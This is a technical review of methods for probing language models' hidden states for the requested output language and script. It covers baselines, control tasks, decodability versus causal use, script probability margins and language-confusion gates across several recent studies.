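An explicit request contains the name of the language, so a program that only counts words could often classify it perfectly. If such a program does as well as the probe, the test prompts provide no evidence that the model has combined those words into a representation of the request. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probes with a classifier that uses only word counts, weighted by rarity, and the same data splits. In three of the five models tested, the probes beat this classifier in most layers.

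Word counts cannot distinguish between paired prompts that name the same two languages in swapped roles. A classifier that counts short phrases could still identify the output language from a phrase like "Summarize it in Hindi", so the baseline should include phrases as well as words, and the test prompts should vary in wording.

Another common baseline is the embedding layer, where each token's vector does not yet depend on its context. In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, average accuracy at this layer was between 18% and 20%, about chance for five languages. This is only weak evidence against simpler explanations, because the probe read only the last token of each sentence, which is often a punctuation mark. If every prompt ends with the same token, its embedding is always the same and accuracy must be at chance. If accuracy rises at the next layer,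 attention may simply have copied in the identities of earlier words. A fairer baseline averages the embeddings of all the tokens in the prompt. A probe that does no better than this baseline may be detecting only which words are present.

### Random labels and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the hidden states it is given. To separate the two, they defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task with random labels. For parts of speech in ELMo, selectivity was 26.0 percentage points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the small neural network.

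Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer's probe was more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's probe relied more on recognising individual words. They also restricted the complexity of the linear probe's weights, which raised selectivity to 33.0 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

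Their control tasks label individual words, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply the idea to whole sentences. For language requests, one option is to give each wording a random label. If the grid uses ten wordings for each of the three requests, the researcher randomly assigns each of the 30 to one of the three classes, trains a second probe on these labels and tests it on new questions with the same wordings. If this probe is nearly as accurate as the real one, the real probe could have memorised 30 separate phrases without finding anything that the requests for Hindi have in common.

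*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to hidden states from different positions in a chain of reasoning. The probes predict whether copying a state into another run will lead to the right answer, which happens more often for early positions. One control assigns each position a fixed random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so only the position remains informative. All 50 probes did better on real labels than on shuffled ones.

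The same kind of shuffle works for prompts from real users, whose input and requested languages usually match. Suppose they match in 80% of prompts. If the researcher shuffles the requests among prompts with the same input language, a probe that uses only the input language scores 80% on both the real and the shuffled labels. Its selectivity is zero, which shows that it relies on the input language. Shuffling all the labels in the training set, by contrast, should bring accuracy on new prompts down to chance. If it does not, information is probably leaking between the training and test sets. A single shuffle can give an unusual result by luck, so the researcher should repeat it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses ten shuffles.

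High selectivity is reassuring, but low selectivity does not prove that a probe has merely memorised its task, because success on a control task may also come from the hidden states. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that obtains labels by prompting the language model. The method reached 74.5% on a control task that assigns each word a random part of speech. This made it the least selective method in the comparison by this measure, although another of the paper's tests pointed the opposite way. The paper's explanation is that hidden states contain the identity of each word, which is enough to look up its random label.

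### An untrained model

Another baseline is to fit the same probe to a model with random weights. Belinkov's review cites several studies in which probes recovered significant information from such models. This is unsurprising, since random layers mix the token vectors without necessarily destroying the differences between them, and "Hindi" and "English" are different tokens even in an untrained model. If the probe does equally well on the trained and untrained models, its accuracy is no evidence that training taught the model to represent requests.

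Accuracy alone can also hide differences between a trained network and an untrained one. Hewitt and Liang trained linear probes to identify parts of speech from ELMo's second layer and from a network with random weights that received ELMo's trained word vectors. Accuracy was 96.6% on the trained layer and 96.3% on the untrained network, but selectivity was 31.4 points on the first and 20.6 on the second, so the two probes probably reached similar accuracy by different means. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* includes neither an untrained model nor a control task, so its high accuracies don't show how much of the result depends on training.

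### A nonlinear probe

A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, is mainly useful for checking a linear probe's failures. If a neural network can predict the requested language from some layer but a linear probe cannot, the layer still contains the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. If the two do equally well, a linear probe is sufficient.

In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, the average gap between the neural network and the linear probe was less than one percentage point. It was larger in GPT-OSS-20B, where the neural network averaged 89.9% and the linear probe 85.5%. Both figures come from the paper's results table and are below the 90% minimum its text gives for every model. In that model, the gap for Chinese was 8.5 points, so a linear probe alone would have underestimated how well its hidden states distinguish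 Chinese.

A neural network probe that outperforms a simpler one needs its own control task. When Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which word in a sentence each other word depends on, a neural network was 3.3 points more accurate than a simpler probe. But the neural network scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on a control version with random answers, so its extra accuracy may come more from its own capacity than from information in ELMo's representations.

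### New wordings, domains and languages

A probe for requests should work on phrasings outside its training data. Noël's experiments show how much a direction can depend on phrasing. He combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of presenting an ordinary task, which gave 36 pairs of wordings around identical tasks. When he computed two directions from the same pair of wordings, using different halves of the tasks, their cosine was 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37.

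The choice of wording also changed Noël's conclusions about model size. He measured how well each direction separated test prompts from ordinary ones in four Qwen models of different sizes. Depending on the wording, the correlation between this score and model size ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. He estimated that the reliability of such comparisons, on a scale from 0 to 1, would rise from 0.018 to only 0.021 with unlimited tasks, but to 0.541 with unlimited wordings. He studied models' recognition of tests, and language requests may be less sensitive to wording, but his results suggest that fewer questions with many phrasings are better than 100 questions with one. The researcher should keep several phrasings out of training. If accuracy on these falls to chance, the probe has learned the phrasings in its training data.

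A change of subject or source can be just as damaging. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes probes that predict how well language learners write. Their average agreement with the correct ratings, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.587 on texts from the collections used in training to 0.379 on texts from other collections. Their advantage over a simple baseline fell from 0.141 to 0.043. The paper attributes this to the probes picking up on a text's language and topic instead of the writer's proficiency. A probe trained on short factual questions should therefore also be tested on requests for summaries, emails and computer code.

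A softmax probe trained on English, Hindi and Spanish has no class for Swahili, so it cannot correctly classify requests for Swahili. It can still be tested on prompts written in Swahili that request Hindi. A drop in accuracy on these prompts would suggest that the probe depends on the languages of its training questions. A script probe can also be tested on requests for new languages, as in the Hindi-to-Serbian test.

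### Why decodable does not mean used

A probe that passed all these checks would show that a classifier can recover the request from the model's hidden states, even for new prompts, but not that the model uses this information to choose its output language. In the two-coordinate example, the first coordinate alone identifies the request 84% of the time. If every later layer gave that coordinate a weight of zero, changing it from 0 to 2 would not affect the reply, but the probe would be just as accurate.

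Models can also encode information their task does not require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tests this with training datasets in which a linguistic property has the same value in every example, so the property cannot help with the task. According to Belinkov, probes could still learn to predict the property from the resulting models' hidden states. In a language model, each layer adds to the hidden state, so a trace of the word "Hindi" may remain many layers after the last one that used it.

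A direction can carry real information about a behaviour without contributing to it, even when its score is statistically significant. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looks for directions that predict when a model will give up its answer. In one small Qwen model, the direction scored 0.632, significantly better than directions fitted to shuffled labels, but removing it did not change the model's behaviour. Removing another model's direction, which scored 0.710, also had no effect. Removing the strongest of the three, which scored 0.778, reduced the share of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold score.

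Even a useful probe can rely on information that the model doesn't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) takes a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B and breaks it down into features, which are recurring patterns that a separate network finds in the hidden states. Only about 12% of the features most closely aligned with the probe were also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing these shared features reversed the answer in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features aligned only with the probe and 1% for random features.

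Probes with similar accuracy can also give directions that differ greatly in their effect on the model. In *The Geometry of Truth*, logistic regression (the two-class form of softmax regression) and the difference of means classified statements about equally well. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats false statements exactly like true ones, adding the logistic regression direction in LLaMA-2-13B scored 0.13 and adding the difference of means scored 0.77. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment was not the best one for steering in any of their three models. Two probes could both identify requests for Hindi 97% of the time, but only one might give a direction that changes the language of the reply.

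## What probes have found at each layer

Most published probes classify the language or script of the text a model is reading, because that label is the easiest to obtain. In one study, a probe could identify the language of a sentence after the first layer, while in others, language or script became clearly separable only much later.

### A jump after the first layer

*How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* trained probes to identify the input language of sentences from the XNLI dataset, which were in English, Spanish, French, German or Chinese. The probes used the last token's hidden state at each of 268 layers across six models. Accuracy rose by an average of 76.4 percentage points from layer 0 (the embeddings) to layer 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 20.0% to 99.8%.

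Accuracy in later layers varied more than the paper's summary suggests. The summary gives an average of 99.8% for linear probes, but the six models' averages in the results table range from 85.5% to 96.2%. Lower accuracy on Chinese accounts for much of the difference. At layer 1, the probes recognised 65.0% of Chinese sentences in OpenR1-7B and 76.2% in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with over 99% for each of the other languages. In GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy on Chinese fell from 96.9% at layer 1 to 59.2% at the last layer.

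The paper concludes that models distinguish languages by structures learned in training and not by surface features of the script. The jump is weak evidence for this, because the hidden states given to the probe at layer 0 probably contained no information about the script. In OpenMath2-8B, the probe scored 20% on English, 0% on Spanish and Chinese, and 40% on French and German. Five training runs would produce these scores if one run labelled every sentence English, two labelled every sentence French, and two labelled every sentence German. Llama-3.1-8B's score of 20% on all five languages fits the same pattern. Chinese sentences normally end in their own full stop (。), which a probe should detect easily, so the last position may have held the same token in every language, such as padding or an end marker.

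Attention at layer 1 could produce the jump just by copying in earlier words, because a few words like "the", "der" or "les" are enough to identify a European language, and almost any character identifies Chinese. The low early scores for Chinese suggest that the probes did not rely on script alone, since script should make Chinese the easiest of the five languages to identify. But the probes could still have relied on vocabulary, and the paper has no baseline that uses only the words.

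### Comparing language directions with the vocabulary

The paper also compares the probe's weights for each language with the vectors of the tokens in the model's vocabulary, and assigns each token to the language whose weights have the highest cosine similarity with its vector. At the layer where a language has the most tokens, it then calculates the share of them written in that language. For Chinese, the share was 16.43% in three models trained on substantial amounts of Chinese and 3.90% in two trained mostly on English. The paper attributes this difference to the training data, which it says leaves a "structural imprint" on the model.

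These percentages need a baseline. If 16% of a model's vocabulary were Chinese, a random selection of tokens would be about 16% Chinese, so the difference could come entirely from the tokenizer. The five models also belong to only two families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of training data from other differences between the families.

For Spanish, French and German, the share was between 0.3% and 2.0%. The paper interprets this as a sign that the directions capture something more abstract than token identity. But its method identifies these languages by their accented letters, so Spanish "mesa", French "table" and German "Haus" would not count. Some of the directions are also unreliable. In GPT-OSS-20B, German has its largest share of the vocabulary at layer 0, where the probe identified no German sentences correctly.

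### Languages that share a script

Comparing languages that share a script is a stronger test of whether models distinguish languages by more than script. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied eight languages written in Latin letters, four Germanic and four Romance, in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They computed a direction for each of the 28 language pairs by averaging the differences between the unembedding vectors of words and their translations, which doesn't require training a classifier.

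To compare two directions *u* and *v*, they used a covariance-adjusted inner product:

⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = *u*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *v*

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors across the whole vocabulary. The adjustment gives less weight to coordinates that vary greatly among tokens. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, and two language directions are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their ordinary cosine similarity is 0.98, so they point in almost the same direction. Their adjusted inner product is (10 × 10)/100 + (1 × −1)/1 = 0, so after the adjustment they are at right angles.

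By this measure, most directions that had no language in common were nearly orthogonal. As Marinov and colleagues point out, this can happen by default in high-dimensional spaces, so the exceptions, which tended to involve related languages, are more informative.

Marinov and colleagues also projected the model's representations of Wikipedia passages onto the directions. French and Spanish passages separated clearly along directions that involved either language and overlapped along the German–English one. A Wikipedia passage normally continues in the same language, so the label is both the input language and the language the model should produce next. The projection is proportional to the average difference in logits between words in the two languages, so it is also closely tied to the output.

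These results support the view that models distinguish languages by more than script, though spelling also contributes. Directions involving German overlapped with a direction for capitalisation, which Marinov and colleagues connect to German's capitalised nouns. They left changes across layers to future work, so their results do not show at which layer languages become separable.

### A later rise with 32 languages

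*CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for changing a model's output language, reports that languages separate at much later layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions. For each of 32 languages, it trained a probe to distinguish web text in that language from text in the others, using 100,000 samples of each class, so the label was again the input language. Accuracy exceeded 99% only from layer 14 of 32, and the paper concludes that language-specific information is concentrated in layers 16 to 32.

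The threshold explains part of the conflict, since a probe that first passes 99% at layer 14 might already have reached 98% at layer 2. The task was also harder because the 32 languages include close relatives, such as Danish and Norwegian or Czech and Slovak. The samples appear to have been single tokens from running text. A comma or a surname near the start of a text carries little information about its language, whereas the hidden state at the end of a complete sentence can draw on every word before it.

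*CLaS-Bench* also uses measures that can keep rising after accuracy has levelled off. One is the Fisher ratio, the squared distance between two class means divided by the variance within the classes. If both classes are normally distributed and their means are 4 standard deviations apart, the ratio is 16 and the best classifier is 97.7% accurate. At 8 standard deviations, the ratio is 64 but accuracy is only 2.3 points higher. The Fisher ratio can therefore peak in a late layer even when a probe works well in much earlier ones.

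### Hindi and Arabic in two scripts

Gurgurov and colleagues probed for the script of the input. They used 900 sentence pairs, one sentence in the language's usual script and the other in Latin letters, and averaged the hidden states over each sentence. For Hindi and Arabic, accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B rose from near chance in the early layers to near 100% in the later ones. The average hidden states for the two scripts also became less similar with depth.

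The low accuracy in early layers is surprising. Hindi in Devanagari and Hindi in Latin letters share few tokens apart from digits and punctuation, so a probe should be able to identify the script from the average of a sentence's token embeddings. Even Llama 3's byte-level pieces of Devanagari differ from its tokens for Latin text. Averaging should make the task easier, because every word in the sentence contributes evidence.

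The way the probe was trained is a more likely explanation. The paper does not describe any normalisation, regularisation or split between training and test data. If the hidden states in early layers are small and the probe was trained by gradient descent for a fixed number of steps, its weights may have barely moved from their random starting values. In plain gradient descent, making the hidden states 100 times smaller makes the probe's scores change 10,000 times more slowly. Regularisation alone would explain the result less well, because it makes a probe less confident but does not necessarily make it choose the wrong class. Refitting the probe on standardised hidden states, or using the difference of means, would test whether the training is responsible.

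A linear probe could classify perfectly in early layers even if the class means there have high cosine similarity. For example, class means of (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but the second coordinate separates the classes perfectly if it varies little within each class.

In Aya-Expanse-8B and Aya-Expanse-32B, accuracy was high in most layers. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the probe was overfitting because these models carry a stronger signal. Overfitting is possible with thousands of coordinates and at most 1,800 sentences per language, but the same is true for Llama, so overfitting cannot explain why only Llama's early layers scored near chance. We would expect Aya's results if the script can be identified from the tokens themselves from the start.

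### The same audio in two scripts

*Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration* labels its data by the script that the model, Whisper, produces. Whisper's encoder processes audio, and its decoder writes the transcript. The researchers had Whisper transcribe the same recordings twice, each time giving the decoder a short text in the script they wanted. For Serbian, this was "Ovo je srpska rečenica" or "Ово је српска реченица", meaning "This is a Serbian sentence." For Mandarin, the Simplified and Traditional versions of the text differed in only two of seven characters.

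A difference-of-means probe separated the two scripts in every decoder layer for both languages on held-out recordings. The same recordings were used for both scripts, so the scripts could not differ in subject or speaker. The Mandarin result shows that the probe can detect more than the difference between Latin and non-Latin letters.

However, the researchers averaged the hidden states over the tokens of the finished transcript, so even at the first layer the probe could detect the script of text already written. The text given to the decoder at the start is another clue to the script. The researchers suggest that a first-layer probe could predict the script early enough to decide whether to intervene, but their experiment does not test this.

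The design also cannot separate the requested script from the script Whisper produced, because the researchers kept only transcripts that closely matched a reference in the intended script. This filter removes cases where Whisper ignored the request.

Whisper offers a better test when it is given no starting text. In that setting, Serbian transcripts from the large-v2 model scored 0.81 against Latin references and 0.30 against Cyrillic ones, where 1 is an exact match, so the model seems to use both scripts. A probe applied before the first written token could predict which script will follow. The decoder would have no sample of either script at that point, so success would be evidence that its hidden states encode the script of the coming output.

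### Why some results are early and others late

The main differences between the studies are in the label and in the hidden states that the probe receives:

| Study | Label | Hidden state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* | Input language (5) | Last token of a sentence | Large jump at layer 1 |
| *CLaS-Bench* | Input language (32) | Apparently single tokens | Above 99% from layer 14 |
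| Gurgurov and colleagues | Input script | Average over a sentence | Late rise in Llama, high in most layers in Aya |
| *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration* | Produced script | Average over a transcript | Separable in every decoder layer |

A probe can succeed at an early layer if it reads a hidden state that has gathered information from a whole sentence, or an average over the sentence, because either contains many clues to language and script. A single token's hidden state may contain almost none until attention has added context. The effect of model type is less clear. Probes succeed early in Llama-3.1-8B in one study and late in its instruction-trained version in another, so choices about the data and the probe probably account for much of the difference.

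The later increase in separation may occur partly because the hidden state at each position in the final layers has to support a prediction of the next token. When a model reads a French article, both the current and the next token are usually French, so a probe for French could rely on the current token in early layers and the predicted token in late ones. A high score at every layer would not show that the probe was using the same information throughout.

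*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) gives some support to this account. It uses networks to break a model's computations into features and trace the connections between them across layers. Conversion into a particular output language depended mainly on a few late-layer features, which drew on early-layer features and the token embeddings. Information about language can therefore be present early but contribute to the output much later.

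A rise in probe accuracy with depth does not by itself show an abstract representation. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), the accuracy of probes for three types of reasoning rose from near chance in early layers to 100% at layer 32, about four-fifths of the way through the model. This was far better than with shuffled labels, but further tests showed that differences in task format explained the result entirely. A late rise in accuracy for language or script therefore needs the same checks as an early jump.

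### The missing test of the requested language

No published study appears to have trained a linear probe on the requested language at the last prompt token while varying the input language independently. In related work, *LinguaMap* (2026) uses the logit lens to study the mechanisms behind a model's choice of output language, which it describes as unclear. Lasnier and colleagues study attention heads to separate the identification of a target language from the meaning of a translation.

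Probes trained on input language cannot reliably identify the requested output language. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* fits a probe to hidden states from text in various languages and then applies it to other tasks. The probe sometimes assigned a higher probability to an irrelevant non-English language than to the language relevant to the task. It measures how closely a hidden state resembles those from text in each language, and the closest match may not be the language the user wants.

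Researchers have already applied the necessary methods to other questions. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) calls the last prompt token the conventional place to study how a prompt affects hidden states, and *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) fits a probe at that token in every layer.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* shows how to control for a known confound, in this case prompt length. Its probe predicted whether a model would solve a programming task with an AUC of 0.881, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Prompt length alone reached 0.657. In another version of the experiment, the researchers used regression to estimate how prompt length affected each coordinate of the hidden state and subtracted that effect before training the probe. The same method could remove the average effect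 of the input language, but it would need prompts where the input and requested languages often differ, since otherwise it would remove the effect of the request too.

*CLaS-Bench* combines 70 questions in each of 32 languages with requests for answers in each language, which makes its prompts suitable for testing such a probe. With the instruction "Respond in English", Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored only 7.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines use of the right language with relevance. In one example, it answered a Russian question in Russian despite the instruction. A probe at the last prompt token could help show whether the hidden states encoded the request in such cases.

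## Comparing the probe with the model's next-token probabilities

A probe for the requested language gives one probability per language, whereas the model gives one for every token in its vocabulary. The script margin makes the two comparable. If the probability mass of a script, *P*(*S*), is the total probability of its tokens, the margin between Devanagari and Latin is

*M* = ln *P*(Devanagari) − ln *P*(Latin).

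A margin of 0 means the two scripts are equally likely, and each increase of 0.69 doubles the odds in favour of Devanagari. A script's probability mass can be a sum over many tokens. *Language Confusion Gate* sorts the 151,936 tokens of Qwen3's vocabulary into 94,666 in Latin script, 27,658 with Chinese or Japanese characters, 10,355 symbols and 19,257 others, including those in Devanagari.

### Script mass and the most probable token

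The script with the most probability mass may not be the script of the most probable token. Suppose only six tokens are plausible next tokens: five Devanagari tokens with a logit of 2 and one Latin token with a logit of 3. This could happen if a Hindi answer might begin in several ways but an English one would almost certainly begin with "The". The softmax function gives each Devanagari token a weight of e² = 7.4, or 36.9 in total, and the Latin token a weight of e³ = 20.1. Devanagari therefore holds 65% of the mass, and the margin is 0.61. But each Devanagari token has a probability of only 13%, and the Latin token has 35%, so greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, picks the Latin one.

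If the software samples tokens at random, how often it produces Devanagari depends on its settings. Sampling from the full distribution produces Devanagari 65% of the time. This falls to 40% at a temperature of 0.5, which doubles every logit before the softmax, and to 27% if the software samples only from the two most probable tokens. A probe that gives Devanagari a probability of 0.65 would match the model's probability mass on Devanagari, but its prediction would differ from the script of most replies at the last two settings.

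Instead of using the margin, one can compare the most probable token in each script. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng, 2026) uses this kind of comparison to correct a model's output. When the best token in the target language and the best token outside it have similar probabilities, the method adds a constant, α, to the logits of all target-language tokens. This leaves the relative probabilities of those tokens unchanged and raises the margin by exactly α. In the six-token example, an α of 0.5 would raise Devanagari's mass from 65% to 75%, but greedy decoding would still choose a Latin token, because switching to Devanagari requires an α above 1.

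### Why no linear probe matches the margin exactly

Most current models normalise the last hidden state before applying the unembedding. If *h* is the normalised state and *e*ᵢ is the unembedding vector of token *i*, the token's logit is *e*ᵢ · *h*. The log-odds between two tokens are the difference between their logits:

ln(*p*ᵢ / *p*ⱼ) = (*e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ) · *h*

This is linear in *h* and has the same form as a two-class linear probe with weights *e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ, which the researcher can read from the model without training anything.

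The margin between two sets of tokens has a different form:

*M* = ln Σᵢ exp(*e*ᵢ · *h*) − ln Σⱼ exp(*e*ⱼ · *h*)

The first sum runs over Devanagari tokens and the second over Latin ones. Each term is a log-sum-exp, a smooth approximation to the largest logit in the set, and the difference between two of them is generally not linear in *h*. For example, suppose hidden states have two coordinates, the two Devanagari tokens have unembedding vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the only Latin token has (0, 0). The margin is ln(e² + e⁻²) ≈ 2.02 at both *h* = (0, 2) and *h* = (0, −2). A linear function would also be 2.02 at their midpoint, (0, 0), but the margin there is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

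The direction in which the margin rises fastest also varies from prompt to prompt. It is the average unembedding vector of the Devanagari tokens minus that of the Latin tokens, with each token weighted by its share of its script's total probability. A question about a capital city and a request for a recipe make different opening words likely, so they give different directions. A linear probe has only one direction, but it can still approximate the margin well if the same few tokens dominate each script in all the prompts, as they might in a test set of only short factual questions.

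### A formal result on linear probing

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, give a condition under which a linear probe reproduces a model's next-token probabilities exactly. They consider a text *s* followed by a question *q*, such as "Is the text written in English?", and a small set of replies, such as "yes" and "no". Their definition of linear probing requires weights *W* and constants *b* that satisfy this equation for every text:

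softmax(*W f*(*s*) + *b*) = the model's probabilities for the replies after *s* and *q*, rescaled to add up to one

Here *f*(*s*) is the final hidden state for the text alone, so the probe has to predict the model's reply without the question. This is possible if adding the question always changes the hidden state according to the same linear rule, *f*(*s* + *q*) = *A f*(*s*) + *a*, at least in the directions that distinguish the replies. The logit of a reply with unembedding vector *e* is then

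*e* · (*A f*(*s*) + *a*) = (*A*ᵀ*e*) · *f*(*s*) + *e* · *a*.

The probe's weights for that reply are *A*ᵀ*e* and its constant is *e* · *a*.

For language requests, *s* could be the whole prompt about France, *q* "Which language should the answer be in?", and the replies "Hindi" and "English". A probe that met the definition would predict which language the model names when asked. The model could still answer in a different language, as models occasionally did when Oh and colleagues had them choose a language before answering.

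Marconato and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, this property holds either for all models with the same next-token distribution or for none of them. They need the conditions because a hidden state can have components that do not affect any logit. Two models could differ in those components and still give identical probabilities. A probe that relied on such a component could identify requests for Hindi in one model and fail in the other, although both would write the same replies. The theorem does not establish whether any real model follows the linear rule, and two separately trained models are unlikely to have exactly the same distribution.

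### Tokens that do not reveal their script

Computing the mass of a script requires a script label for every token, but some tokens contain only part of a character. Computers store each Devanagari character as three bytes. The first byte is the same for Devanagari, Bengali, Tamil and Thai, and the second identifies the script as Devanagari. A token that contains only the first byte could therefore begin a character in any of these scripts.

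*Language Confusion Gate* describes one way to label such fragments. The method finds the range of characters that the first two bytes could begin, then checks whether it overlaps the Chinese or Japanese blocks of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. It counts fragments it cannot place as symbols. If the script margin used this rule, it could leave out much of the probability on Devanagari in a model like Llama 3, whose tokenizer splits Devanagari into byte-level pieces.

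*TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the model finish the character. The method retrains a model at the first token where a reply switches to the wrong language, so it must identify which candidate tokens lead to a wrong script. It takes the most probable candidates, usually 16, lets the model continue each one for three more tokens and decodes the result. A character takes at most four bytes, so three more tokens complete it even if each token holds only one byte. The method needs a separate continuation for every candidate, which would be impractical for the whole vocabulary.

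Digits, punctuation and spaces belong to no script. An answer to "When did the French Revolution begin?" could open with "1789" in either language. Suppose such neutral tokens hold 98% of the probability mass, Devanagari 1.5% and Latin 0.5%. The margin is ln(1.5/0.5) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1, the same as if Devanagari held 75% and Latin 25%, but it describes only 2% of the distribution. The researcher should therefore report the neutral mass next to the margin. If the neutral mass is large, the researcher can also let the model generate text until a letter is likely to come next, and compute the margin there. The reply will have already started by then, but a digit or a quotation mark reveals little about its language.

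Counting tokens in the wrong script can fail to detect output in the wrong language when the two languages share an alphabet. Ukarapol and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct summarise news articles in eight languages. When the prompt did not specify the language of the summary, on average only 0.24% of tokens in the French summaries were in the wrong script, but a language identification program judged 40.6% of those summaries to be in the wrong language. For Russian, which does not share its alphabet with English, the figures were 80.7% and 92.5%.

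For English and romanized Hindi, the researcher therefore has to classify longer stretches of text, because language identification is unreliable on short ones. Philippy and colleagues apply it only to lines of more than four words. As a substitute for the margin, the researcher can sample 20 replies to the same prompt and take the logarithm of the ratio of Hindi replies to English ones. With 15 replies in Hindi and 5 in English, this gives 1.1, with a standard error of about 0.5. This is much less precise than a margin computed from the output distribution, so the researcher would need more samples or many prompts.

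### How small risks add up over a reply

A reply can start in the right script and slip later. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being in the wrong script and the tokens are independent, the chance of at least one slip in 500 tokens is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 39%. The script margin at each position would still favour the right script by about 6.9, so each reading would look safe on its own.

Choo and colleagues tested four models that should have replied in Chinese, Arabic, Korean or Japanese. On average, 99.92% of words were free of wrong-language characters, but only 96.68% of replies were entirely free of them. These averages ignore English words, which are often legitimate as technical terms and abbreviations. When the researchers counted English as an error, the share of error-free replies fell to 63.27%. Changing the definition of an error made a larger difference than any of the training methods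 they compared.

Errors are not independent, because each token becomes part of the context for the next. If they were, the two averages would imply replies of about 42 words. Longer replies would mean that the errors were concentrated in fewer of them. Training can also change this concentration. After ordinary fine-tuning on correct replies, the share of clean words stayed at 99.92%, but the share of clean replies rose to 99.14%. After training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, the share of clean words fell slightly, to 99.72%, while the share of clean replies rose to 98.31%. The result of a comparison with a probe could therefore depend on whether the researcher scores words or replies.

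In Marchisio and colleagues' benchmark, a reply passes if a language identification program assigns every line to the expected language. This measure detects a French reply that switches to English halfway through, which a script count would miss, but it may miss a single foreign word in a long line. Philippy and colleagues used the measure on six small models and found no consistent relationship between language confusion and performance on other tasks, so task accuracy is not a substitute for checking the language.

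### What happens at a confusion point

*Language Confusion Gate* defines a confusion point as a position where the candidates for sampling include a token in a different language from the previous token. To find such points, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B translation tasks whose reference translations contain no Latin letters. A wrong-language token ranked first at 56.74% of these points, but the top three tokens included one in the right language at 99.29% of them.

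These figures describe only the rare positions where a slip was already possible. They explain why greedy decoding barely helps. Qwen3-8B put a Chinese or Japanese character in 4.5% of its translations by mistake with normal sampling, and in 4.2% with greedy decoding. The high rank of correct-language tokens also suggests that the model usually has a suitable continuation available. This rank is weaker evidence that the model still represents the request, because the preceding words of the translation already indicate the right language.

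One reason a wrong-language token can win is the length, or norm, of its unembedding vector. A logit is the product of three factors:

logit = ‖*h*‖ × ‖*e*‖ × cos(*h*, *e*)

At a given position, the norm of the hidden state, ‖*h*‖, is the same for every candidate token, but ‖*e*‖ varies. Suppose ‖*h*‖ is 100, a Thai token has a norm of 1.0 and a cosine of 0.20 with the hidden state, and a Chinese token has a norm of 1.2 and a cosine of 0.18. The hidden state is closer in direction to the Thai token, but the Thai token's logit is 20.0 and the Chinese token's is 21.6, so the Chinese token is about five times as likely.

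If norms were unrelated to language, 5% of the tokens in each group would be among the 5% of the vocabulary with the largest norms. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 10.74% for Chinese and Japanese tokens, 4.61% for Latin tokens and 0.14% for tokens in all other scripts. In Llama3.1-8B, they were 4.38%, 5.95% and 1.34%. The paper concludes that large norms favour high-resource languages, those with plenty of training data. Gemma3-12B is a partial exception, with only 0.94% for Chinese and Japanese tokens and 2.40% for the other scripts. The paper notes that norms cannot explain confusion between English and Chinese in general, since tokens in both languages tend to have large norms.

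These norms don't affect a linear probe's score, so the probe might correctly identify a request for Thai from a hidden state that the unembedding turns into a Chinese character.

### A gate trained on the model's own predictions

The paper's remedy is a small two-layer neural network, the gate, which uses the final hidden state to predict which groups of tokens should be allowed next. To create its training targets, the researchers divided each logit by the norm of the token's vector and selected the most likely tokens from the adjusted distribution. Any group containing one of these tokens counted as allowed. They trained the gate on about 78,000 samples in more than 200 languages and left the language model unchanged.

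During generation, the software removes candidates from groups that the gate does not allow. It never removes symbols or tokens from the "other scripts" group, and it always allows the group of the last non-symbol token. The table gives the share of translations with at least one character from the wrong script.

| Model | Chinese or Japanese, without gate | Chinese or Japanese, with gate | Latin, without gate | Latin, with gate |
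|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% | 0.1% | 12.1% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.0% | 0.4% | 8.4% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.4% |
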